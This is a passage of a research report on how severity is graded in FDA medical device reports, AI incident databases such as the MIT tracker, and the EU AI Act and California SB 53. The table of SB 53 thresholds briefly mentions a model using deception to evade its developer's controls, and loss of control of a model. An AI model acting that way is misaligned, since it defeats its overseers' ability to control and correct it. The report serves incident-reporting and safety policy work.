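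Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to send more warning letters, to reject electronic reports that lack the date when the company learned of the event, and perhaps to publish a list of manufacturers with many late reports. Requiring the date would be easy and would fix the 15.5% of reports whose timing nobody can check. Letters could also do a lot of good, because a few companies account for most late reports. A public list, however, would name companies that found old events in their files and reported them, but not companies that never looked. The FDA would need to treat events that a company finds and discloses itself more leniently than those that inspectors find.

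### Recruited hospitals

The GAO suggested in 1986 that the FDA recruit a representative sample of hospitals to report device problems. The health department replied that hospitals had been reluctant to join a similar effort in 1980 and that there had been no money to expand it. By 1997 the FDA was studying the idea again, partly to reduce the number of reports it had to read. In the early 2000s it set up MedSun, a network of volunteer hospitals.

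A sample of this kind could provide the reporting rates needed for the two-sector example. Suppose trained staff at 50 hospitals looked for every serious injury involving a device and found 200, and the FDA had received ordinary reports on 40 of them. The reporting rate for serious injuries at those hospitals would be 20%. The staff could calculate rates for deaths and malfunctions the same way. The hospitals would have to be typical, though, and hospitals that volunteer for a safety network probably report more than most.

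A sample is much worse at finding rare faults. If a defect kills ten patients a year across the country and the sample covers 5% of hospital care, the sample would include an average of one death every two years, so the FDA would still need reports from outside the sample.

### Active surveillance of health records

All the remedies so far depend on someone deciding to report. Active surveillance doesn't, because it searches health records, insurance claims and patient registries for signs of harm, such as repeat operations. These records also include patients whose devices caused no trouble, so they supply the number of uses that is missing from reports. The health system Kaiser Permanente has used registries and health records to identify implants that surgeons had to replace or repair more often than expected.

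Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system for devices in 2012, but progress has been slow. The agency funded a coordinating centre in 2016, and 19 health systems and other organizations were contributing data by March 2024. That July, GAO reported that the FDA planned to begin with two devices by December. MedTech Dive identified them as surgical robots and duodenoscopes, which doctors pass through the mouth to examine the upper intestine.

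One obstacle is that health records often don't show which device a patient received. Manufacturers must put a unique code on each device, but many hospitals don't copy it into the patient's record or the bill. If 500 patients need a second hip operation and their records list only "hip implant", nobody can tell whether one model was responsible. The other obstacle is money. The system costs about $8 million a year, and Congress did not grant the extra $3 million the FDA requested for 2024, according to FedScoop, so the agency has used fees from device companies. By comparison, the FDA expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years.

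Even a complete system would find some grades of harm much more easily than others. Deaths, hospital stays and repeat operations show up clearly in records and bills. But if an infusion pump runs too fast and a nurse stops it within seconds, the patient's record may not mention it, so the FDA would still depend on the nurse or the manufacturer to report it.

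## What do FDA reports show about devices that use AI?

Medical devices that use AI are the one area where the FDA's severity labels already cover harm that may involve AI. There are few reports, most concern a handful of products, and about nine in ten have the event type "malfunction". The reports show that people have been seriously injured while doctors or patients were using AI devices, but not how often the AI caused the injury. They also miss several kinds of failure typical of AI, because these failures produce no single event that anyone would think to report.

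### Finding the reports

MAUDE has no label for AI, so researchers have to start from a separate list of AI-enabled devices that the FDA keeps by hand. Ong, Kale and colleagues found it unclear what counts as AI on that list and doubted that some of the devices belonged there (*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Babic and colleagues took the FDA's files on devices authorised from 2010 to 2023, marked the ones on the AI list, and linked them to device reports. Almost all had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, for which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The final dataset has 823 devices and 943 reports, and two products account for 63% of the reports:

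| Product | Malfunction | Injury | Death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| All others | 310 | 39 | 0 | 349 |
| Total | 857 (90.9%) | 84 (8.9%) | 2 (0.2%) | 943 |

Even if each of the other 349 reports concerned a different device, more than half of the 823 devices would have had no reports.

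Babic and colleagues consider this concentration unusual because fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. But the four most common product codes in their table cover only 82% of the AI reports, so the contrast with other devices is doubtful. They also warn against treating the two products as unsafe, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

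The event types give little information about severity. Most reports on bioMérieux's system are of misidentified microbes. A mistake like that could be harmless, or it could lead a doctor to give the wrong antibiotic to a patient with a life-threatening infection. Both cases could appear as malfunctions if nobody found out what happened to the patient.

A device with few reports can also pose a serious hazard. A platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, both of malfunctions in which an emergency alert failed to reach the right people. Neither patient was seriously harmed, but a similar failure might seriously harm another patient.

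### Missing and doubtful entries

Many of the AI reports lack basic facts about the event:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Babic and colleagues give 73% for the second row, but their counts (610 of 943 reports) come to 65%. The gaps matter because an AI system that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients. But they may have causes other than AI. Two companies supplied most of the reports, and one of them sells directly to consumers, some of whom refused to help with its investigation or never replied.

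Babic and colleagues also describe reports with the wrong event type, but they give no overall error rate, and some of their examples are debatable. In one, software that assesses blood flow to the heart gave a patient a negative result, but the patient later had serious chest pain and a scan showed that the result was wrong. The company reported the event as an injury, then traced the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues call the injury label inaccurate, but serious injuries from user error are also reportable, so it may well be correct.

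The mistake seems clearer in the malfunction reports that describe user errors with the glucose monitor. One user got a false reading because his test strips had expired. If nobody was hurt, the company probably didn't have to report the event.

### Other counts, and one surgical device

Other researchers have found different numbers of reports because they used different lists, dates and ways of matching devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* matched 691 devices by their authorisation numbers and found 489 reports about 36 of those devices. The split by event type was similar, with 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

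A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices on the FDA's list of those that use AI. Only 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. This share probably underestimates AI's involvement, because the person filing a report may not know that software played a part. In an earlier study, reviewers read 429 such reports and judged a quarter of them potentially related to AI.

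The investigation's main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's first three years or so. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

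Surgeons may have used TruDi far more often after 2021, which could explain the increase in reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. To test whether the AI contributed to injuries, an investigator would need the number of operations before and after the software change, and a record of which software version each surgeon used.

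### Recalled devices with no reports

Recalls are a partial check on the reports, because a company may recall a device even if no one has reported harm. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices authorised from 1995 to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation.

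The team searched MAUDE by device and manufacturer name and converted the FDA's problem codes into the IMDRF's device-problem (A) codes. It also collected 179 safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Two researchers coded the notices independently, with a kappa of 0.80, the top of the "substantial" range. These were the most common problems among the recalled devices:

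| Problem | Devices with the problem | Of these, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Usage (A23) | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Software, including AI (A11) | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Output (A09) | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Insufficient information (A26) | 18 | 9 (50%) |

A device can appear in several rows. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with usage problems had a recall rate about 3.3 times as high as devices without them. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 0.97 to 10.71. A safety notice may announce the same correction as a recall, so some overlap between problems and recalls is expected.

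Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Many recalls of "AI devices" are therefore probably unrelated to AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* includes recalls of a probe whose handle could crack and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing.

Ren and colleagues also found that companies recalled 2.6% of devices that had a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing. This fits the idea that poorly tested devices fail more often, though the groups may differ in other ways.

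The most useful result for judging MAUDE is that two studies found no reports there for about two-thirds of recalled AI devices. Ren and colleagues found none for 29 of the 43 recalled devices, and 22 of those 29 had no European safety notice either. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no reports. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they aren't independent evidence.

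In some of these recalls, the company may have fixed a fault before it hurt anyone. Others were for minor matters, such as incomplete quality paperwork. A search by name can also miss reports. Even so, a lack of reports is poor evidence that an AI device has no faults.

### Failures without a reportable event

A device report exists only if somebody notices that something went wrong and suspects the device. This is fairly easy with a broken hip implant, but AI can fail in ways that make it much harder.

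Sometimes nobody notices that the output was wrong. Suppose software marks a chest X-ray as clear, a radiologist agrees, and another hospital finds a tumour 18 months later. The second hospital has no particular reason to ask what the software concluded. In the IMDRF's pneumonia example, there was a report to code because somebody traced the late diagnosis back to the software.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits in which a language model had advised the clinicians. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final records. A system that relied on clinicians to report problems would presumably have missed most of the harmful recommendations.

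In other cases, it isn't clear that a single output was wrong. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may have worked correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, the estimates were too high. Babic and colleagues use this example to show that such a fault is visible only across a group of patients, while a device report describes one event.

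Performance can also decline gradually. Patients may change, so that the software is used on more people unlike those in its training data (covariate shift). Or the same test results may come to indicate a different likelihood of disease (concept drift). Sebin and Sebin cite a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time. If a cancer detector goes from missing 10% of tumours to missing 20%, it misses 100 more cancers among 1,000 patients with tumours, but each one looks like the kind of miss that doctors already expected.

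An average can also hide worse results for one group of patients. If software is right for 92% of 900 patients from one group and 72% of 100 from another, its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who sees three or four patients a year from the smaller group is unlikely to notice the difference. Sebin and Sebin describe an algorithm that measured need by past health care spending and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. A program like this could predict spending accurately and still direct care away from people who needed it, without appearing to malfunction.

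Finally, a clinician may follow bad advice from AI. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Sebin cite, deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them an explanation of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this effect. If a patient is seriously injured this way, FDA rules may require a report. But the hospital may record only that a doctor made the wrong diagnosis, especially if the doctor doesn't realise how much the software influenced the decision.

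Babic and colleagues also describe a tool that is useless. Doctors in a busy emergency department may learn to ignore it, and nobody files a report because nothing has happened.

### Proposals for monitoring AI devices

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to update the FDA every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. The update would also cover performance, including results for different groups of patients. Companies would test whether the software gives similar answers for similar patients, which would show, for example, whether a skin cancer detector calls harmless moles malignant more often on pale skin.

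If each of the 1,357 devices on the FDA's list needed four updates a year, the agency would receive about 5,400 updates. That is far fewer than two million device reports, but an expert would have to read each update. According to Tuoi Tre News, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The updates would also depend on companies looking for problems in their own products.

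Babic and colleagues also suggest that an independent investigator examine deaths and serious injuries before a report is filed. This would probably make the labels more accurate, but it could delay warnings. Investigating after filing would avoid the delay.

A more radical option is to rely less on reports and require a label, like the nutrition label on food, that lists the patient groups the company used to train and test the software. A hospital could then see that a tool tested on middle-aged white men in New York might work less well for young Black women in California. The label would not show whether the tool's performance had actually declined.

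Sebin and Sebin would keep incident reports but add fields for the software version, the AI's output and its level of certainty, what the user did next, the severity of the event and the group of patients affected. They also want the number of uses recorded where it can be defined. These fields would have helped a great deal with TruDi, but they would not help with a missed tumour that nobody traced back to the software.

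The FDA has taken two steps to look beyond individual reports, but neither changes what a device report must contain. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on how to monitor them after approval. The paper has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In November, the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that runs its own network for reporting device problems, said it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

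### Low risk or low reporting

The existing codes can be extended to cover AI, which is one argument against a separate system. The IMDRF has already added codes for faults in AI training and validation, and the kappa of 0.80 in Ren and colleagues' study suggests that people can apply the broader problem codes to AI devices consistently. Ong and colleagues also prefer to add AI terms to existing vocabularies. The evidence supports extending the codes for faults that somebody has already found. Better codes would not reveal a decline in performance that nobody has measured, and finding one requires regular performance checks.

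There may be few reports because AI devices do little harm, but a lower rate of reports doesn't establish a lower rate of harm. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that AI devices had lower rates of adverse events and recalls than other devices cleared through the 510(k) route, such as surgical devices and implants. However, about three-quarters of the AI devices were for radiology, and a missed shadow on a scan is easier to overlook than a broken implant and may never be discovered.

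A later trial of the Kenyan system is better evidence for the low-risk view. Among 9,691 patients, it found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the AI. Bad recommendations can therefore be fairly common without causing measurable harm, perhaps because clinicians reject many of them or because good advice prevents other mistakes. However, two weeks is too short to detect the harm from a missed cancer, and the result may not apply to other kinds of software.

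There could be few reports about AI devices because the devices are safe or because their failures go unnoticed, and the reports alone cannot show which. Hospitals could find out by comparing a random sample of AI outputs with the patients' later diagnoses, then checking which of the serious errors had been reported to the FDA. Finding hardly any serious errors would make it much more plausible that the devices are low-risk. But if hospitals found many, and almost none had been reported, adding codes to the report form would not be enough.

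## How do AI incident databases and laws grade severity today?

AI incident databases have no common scale for severity. The AI Incident Database (AIID) leaves severity out of its basic record. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate project, uses a language model to rate about 1,600 AIID incidents on a five-level scale, but two experts who applied that scale to the same ten incidents agreed only modestly beyond chance. Laws in the EU, California and New York make companies report incidents that meet a threshold for severity, but don't rank the incidents that qualify.

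### Optional taxonomies in the AIID

The basic AIID record has a title, description, date, and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Various groups have added detail to some of the incidents by applying taxonomies, which are sets of labels. The AIID hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that none of them covers the whole database.

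Most of these taxonomies don't grade harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, for example, records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault it had. It marks each label as "known" or "potential", which is a useful way to record doubt. The AIID's editors don't grade harm in their own summaries either. Their latest roundup, AI Incident Database (2026), groups incidents added from May to July by type of harm.

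The exception is the first taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which dates from 2021 and covers 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the definitions and counts for its overall severity field:

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to put right | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, civil liberties, society or politics | 19 |
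| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on money, property, rights, society or politics | 12 |
| Severe | A few people killed or gravely injured, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
| Critical | Many people killed, or serious national or global disruption | Not listed |
| Unclear or unknown | | 16 |

The listed grades cover 99 of the 100 incidents, so at most one was critical. Having a separate category for "unclear" is a strength, as it is in the IMDRF codes.

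Every grade from minor upwards also covers harm that nearly happened. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and one that misses her by an inch would both be graded severe. Another field records whether an incident was a near miss, but the annotators marked it "unclear" for 44 of the 100 incidents. If one of those 44 is graded severe, a reader can't tell from the two fields whether someone died.

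The grades also seem to contain the kind of error that Lalani and colleagues found in FDA reports. Eight incidents are labeled as loss of life, and any incident that causes a death is defined as at least severe. But at most seven incidents can have a grade of severe or critical, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower grade or none. This is despite two annotators classifying every incident independently and colleagues reviewing their work.

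CSET dropped the overall severity grade in its second taxonomy. The new fields, listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, include a "tangible harm level", but this records how close the harm came to happening rather than how severe it was. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains the levels with a self-driving car that fails to recognise a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event, and if the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same failure could plausibly hurt someone another day.

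The second taxonomy also counts deaths and injuries. Annotators must count all injuries "regardless of their severity level", so a lost limb and a scraped elbow each add one to the total. These counts should be easier to agree on than an overall grade, but they reveal little about how badly survivors were hurt. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* break incidents down by sector, the system's level of autonomy and the basis of any discrimination, but not by severity.

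Hoffmann and Frase give no explicit reason for dropping the grade. They planned to add severity and "spread" (how far the harm reached) in a later version, and said research on how to measure them was still under way, especially for intangible harm. They also thought people agree much more readily about a broken arm than about psychological harm or a loss of trust. CSET most likely dropped the grade because it had no measure of severity that it trusted for both tangible and intangible harm.

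### Proposals for new reporting forms

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters indicate whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more specific categories, such as overreliance, intentional misuse or human error. They can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The form also covers the types of harm and the groups that suffered, such as children or businesses, and is meant to quantify how severe the harm was.

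This treatment of cause is better than a simple choice between machine failure and human error, because a reporter can record that an AI system contributed to an accident without claiming it was the only cause. But it requires a lot of analysis at the start, when the reporter may know very little. With the European Commission's draft form, the reporter first describes only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for the final report.

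The OECD also runs a monitor of news reports with a field called "Severity", which separates actual from potential harm but doesn't grade how serious the harm was. The entry for a murder case in Tennessee, in which prosecutors say the accused had consulted ChatGPT, has the severity "AI incident". So does the entry for a scam that used a deepfake of a Brazilian actress to sell fake medicine. An entry about a South Korean project to build a robotic endoscope, with no reported harm, has the severity "AI hazard".

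According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET's 2025 proposal would make it mandatory to report all AI incidents, including near misses, whatever their severity. Each report would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people or organisations affected, and the context. The proposal adds three measures of impact: frequency, remediability (whether anyone can put the harm right) and optionality (presumably whether people could have opted out).

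Keeping these measures separate from severity makes sense because a reader may want to know how easily a harm can be reversed as well as how bad it was at the time. A wrongful deportation, for example, may be much harder to reverse than a wrongly frozen bank account. But the person filing the first report often won't know whether a harm is permanent. Sidhu and colleagues suggest making such fields optional or leaving them for a later report.

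Agarwal and Nene propose a single set of fields for all AI incident databases. One field is "incident severity", which they define as "the level of impact or seriousness of the incident". They found no such field in the AIID or AIAAIC databases. Their general form doesn't list severity levels, so one editor could write "serious" and another "7 out of 10".

They do define four levels in a separate taxonomy for critical digital infrastructure, such as telephone networks and power grids:

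| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Critical | Major nationwide outages, complete system failures |
| High | Significant disruptions, major loss of service quality |
| Moderate | Regional outages, partial loss of service quality |
| Low | Minor interruptions, brief slowdowns |

These levels measure what happened to the network. If a ten-minute fault stopped an emergency call from getting through and the caller died, the incident could still be graded "low". Agarwal and Nene include a separate field for physical harm, which could record the death, but it has no levels.

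### How the MIT tracker rates an incident

The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to grade the severity of every incident. Mylius built it and describes the method in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). A program sends all the news reports about an AIID incident to a language model, which summarises them and lists the harms of each type. The program then prompts the model to rate the severity of each harm.

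In the second step the model gets only the list of harms, not the original reports, because commentary in the reports had led to wrong ratings. This should stop an angry headline from raising the grade, but any harm the model overlooks in the first step goes unrated. The program stores a short justification for each decision, so a reader who disagrees with a rating can see the reasoning the model gave.

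The AI Incident Tracker's severity scale has changed several times. It originally ran from 0 to 10. The release notes for June 2025 (AI Incident Tracker, 2025) describe a simpler scale from 1 to 5, with tighter definitions, and the reclassification of every incident. Reclassifying them was important because a 4 on the old scale means something very different from a 4 on the new one.

The tracker originally rated ten types of harm, based on CSET's work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, bringing the total to 13. Each type has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale applies to single incidents, so it misses harm that builds up over many of them, such as job losses spread across thousands of employers.

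### What the levels mean

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the project, published the full thresholds for the ten-type version when it used them in a survey of experts about future AI risks. Four of the ten types show how differently the levels work:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or noticeable bias |
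| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy in a society | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
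| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression worldwide |

The current version keeps all ten types and the same number of levels, but its thresholds may have changed since then.

Because the scale extends to the end of humanity, it has little detail for the harms that fill FDA reports. Losing both legs counts as a "minor" harm. One death and 99 deaths are both level 3. The woman whose infusion pump put her in hospital for two nights would be level 1 or 2, depending on whether her confusion counts as a minor or a moderate injury. FDA event types are much coarser overall, but they put a single death in the top category.

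Most of the levels also combine how badly each person suffered with how many people suffered. In the privacy column, the number of people largely determines the grade. A leak of the HIV status of 500 people would be level 2, while a leak of two million names and email addresses would probably be level 4, even though most people would much rather have their email address leaked than their HIV status.

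The grade depends heavily on what one record covers. Suppose a faulty fraud detector, like the one in the Dutch benefits scandal, cost 10,000 families $20,000 each. A record for one family would get level 2 for financial loss, while a record for all 10,000 families would get level 4, because the total loss is $200 million.

Two of the definitions have clearer faults. A loss between $10 billion and $100 billion has no level. The column for differential treatment has no numbers, and few editors could reliably tell "systemic" discrimination (level 2) from "institutionalised" discrimination (level 3). Mylius found that the model and human checkers disagreed more often on types of harm with descriptions like these than on those with numbers.

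The tracker's incident search, run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, lets users sort incidents by their highest score on any type of harm. Sorting this way treats a level 3 for one type of harm as equivalent to a level 3 for another, though Mylius doesn't claim they are equally bad.

### Most ratings are 1

"Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a rating of 1 for physical harm can mean that nobody was hurt, that someone had a bruise, or that the journalist didn't mention injuries. IMDRF's health-impact codes distinguish these cases.

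This rule produces many ratings of 1. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed a copy of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. For each of the ten types of harm, the tracker separately rated direct harm, indirect harm that followed from it, and harm that the model inferred from the account, giving 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in all. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1, and only ten were rated 5.

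Under the published thresholds, level 5 means a loss of at least $100 billion, and it would be surprising if those ten incidents had each directly cost that much. The model may have overrated some of them, counted falls in share prices as direct losses, or used different thresholds. The data also contains some zeros, although the scale starts at 1. Giudici and colleagues treat a zero as no recorded harm, but a rating of 1 can mean that too.

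Because so many of the ratings are 1, raw agreement is a very poor test of them. A rater who gave every incident a 1 for direct financial harm, without reading any reports, would match the tracker 78% of the time but miss all ten incidents at the top of the scale.

The same problem affects two raters who do use the whole scale. If both assigned ratings at random in the tracker's proportions, they would both choose 1 for 61% of incidents (0.78 × 0.78). Matches on the other ratings would raise their agreement to somewhere between 62% and 65%, depending on how the remaining incidents are spread. Suppose they actually agreed on 80% of incidents. Their kappa would be at most

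(0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

and could be as low as 0.43. For rarer types of harm the distortion is worse. On an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reported that only one incident had a rating above 1 for direct environmental damage. Nearly any two raters would have agreed about the environment almost perfectly.

The skew can also mislead people who analyse the finished ratings. Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly the ratings for each type of harm are spread over the five levels. Environmental harm had the highest value, largely because almost all its ratings are at the bottom of the scale. Malicious content had the lowest, although it had the highest direct ratings of any type on their separate measure of severity. They suggest that types with high values "may warrant closer examination", but warn that a high value does not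 mean greater severity.

### Agreement between people and language models

The first check on the tracker's ratings was an informal one by Mylius, who compared some of them with a person's judgment. He estimated that about 20% of incidents had severity ratings that were off by one or two points. A few were off by much more, sometimes because the news reports were thin or inconsistent. He made these checks in or before April 2025, when the scale still ran from 0 to 10. The 20% figure can't be applied to the current ratings, because a two-point error is much more serious on the current five-level scale.

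The tracker's website now makes the stronger claim that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The evidence is a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with a background in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm for each incident, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus. Eight language models rated the same incidents, and the team compared each model's ratings with the consensus.

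The claim is accurate for several of the models, but matching the human reviewers is a low standard because the two didn't agree very well on severity. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, which is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale and well below the 0.61 that Forrey and colleagues found for the nine-category index of medication errors. Forrey's raters had an easier task, though, because they graded short written scenarios on one kind of harm.

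The comparison also slightly favors the models. The team compared the reviewers with each other, but compared each model with a consensus that two people had reached after discussion. Discussion should remove some careless mistakes, which makes a consensus easier to agree with than one person's first attempt.

Ten incidents are too few to settle much. Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 27B, two of the models that beat the human standard by the widest margins, were among the smaller and cheaper ones, which probably reflects the sample more than the models. Haiku was also the least consistent. Over three runs on the same incidents, it gave the same answer 69% of the time on average across all the taxonomies, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. The pilot didn't test the three newer types of harm, and psychological and epistemic harm could well be the hardest to rate.

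Reviewers can agree on most ratings and still have a low kappa. If most of their ratings were 1, a few disagreements about the rest would be enough to lower it. But the other ratings are the ones that matter, because the 1s record what is obvious without a severity scale, such as that a biased translation did not damage the power grid.

The MIT team plans a larger study. In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still described systematic validation as unfinished on its page *How is AI harming us?* and called the patterns in the data "indicative". For now, the ratings can help someone decide which of 1,600 incidents to read first, but they can't support a claim that one kind of AI system does more serious harm than another.

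### Harm spread across several categories

Even accurate ratings can understate an incident whose harm falls into several categories. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The test covered ten cases and used MIT's harm categories and a five-level scale, with level 4 as the threshold for a response.

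Two cases reached level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any, and the scale has no rule for combining scores across categories. In one case, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The other case concerned psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

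Gomez and colleagues still classed both cases as needing escalation, after grouping many small harms into one larger incident. That seems right, but they must have relied partly on their own judgment, because neither case met the written definition of level 4. The tracker's new categories for psychological harm and child sexual abuse should help with such cases, but not when the harm is spread evenly over existing categories.

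They also want severity grades to reflect who was hurt, since a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. This is true, but it would be better to record the person's vulnerability in its own field. If it raised the grade instead, a later reader couldn't tell a grave harm to a healthy adult from a milder harm to a child.

### Thresholds in the new laws

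The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, set their reporting thresholds in quite different ways. Sidhu and colleagues set out both definitions:

| Law | Reportable event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A person's death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
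| | Breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| | Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Same |
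| | Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Same |
| | A model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy.

The EU's reporting deadlines, like the FDA's, reflect urgency rather than severity. A serious and irreversible power grid failure must be reported within two days but a death within ten days, presumably because other parts of the grid may still be in danger.

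As adopted in 2024, the AI Act set August 2026 as the general start date for the duty to report serious incidents. It required makers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, because EU device law already covered deaths and injuries. Amendments may since have changed either provision. If the limit still applies, a count of serious incidents under the AI Act would leave out most patients injured by medical AI, making medicine look safer than it is.

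The EU definition sets no numerical threshold for terms such as "serious harm to a person's health", and Gomez and colleagues doubt that companies can apply it. To recognise a breach of fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant legal duty, decide what counts as breaking each one, and work out what a breach would look like in its own data. The EU rule also requires actual harm or an actual breach, so it excludes near misses, whereas the FDA's rule covers some malfunctions that caused no harm.

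Sidhu and colleagues see another gap in the Commission's draft form, because its questions about who was affected focus on users. AI systems can also harm people who don't use them, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car or a family that a tax office's algorithm wrongly accuses of fraud.

California's law has the opposite problem, since its threshold for a catastrophe is precise but very high. Gomez and colleagues give it as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In their example, a cyberattack that exposed 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall far below it. The other clauses have much lower thresholds. If a developer lost control of a frontier model and one person broke a wrist, the developer would have to report it. But if someone used the same model in an attack that killed 40 people,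 none of the four clauses would clearly apply.

SB 53 also makes some incidents reportable only if they cause an injury, even when the developer is unlikely to learn of one. A company can detect that someone has copied its model's weights, but it cannot see what the thieves do with them. Gomez and colleagues would make such a theft reportable at once. They compare it to a single case of smallpox, which countries must report to the World Health Organization without waiting to see how many people fall ill. At present, only SB 53's clause on deceptive models requires a report without an injury.

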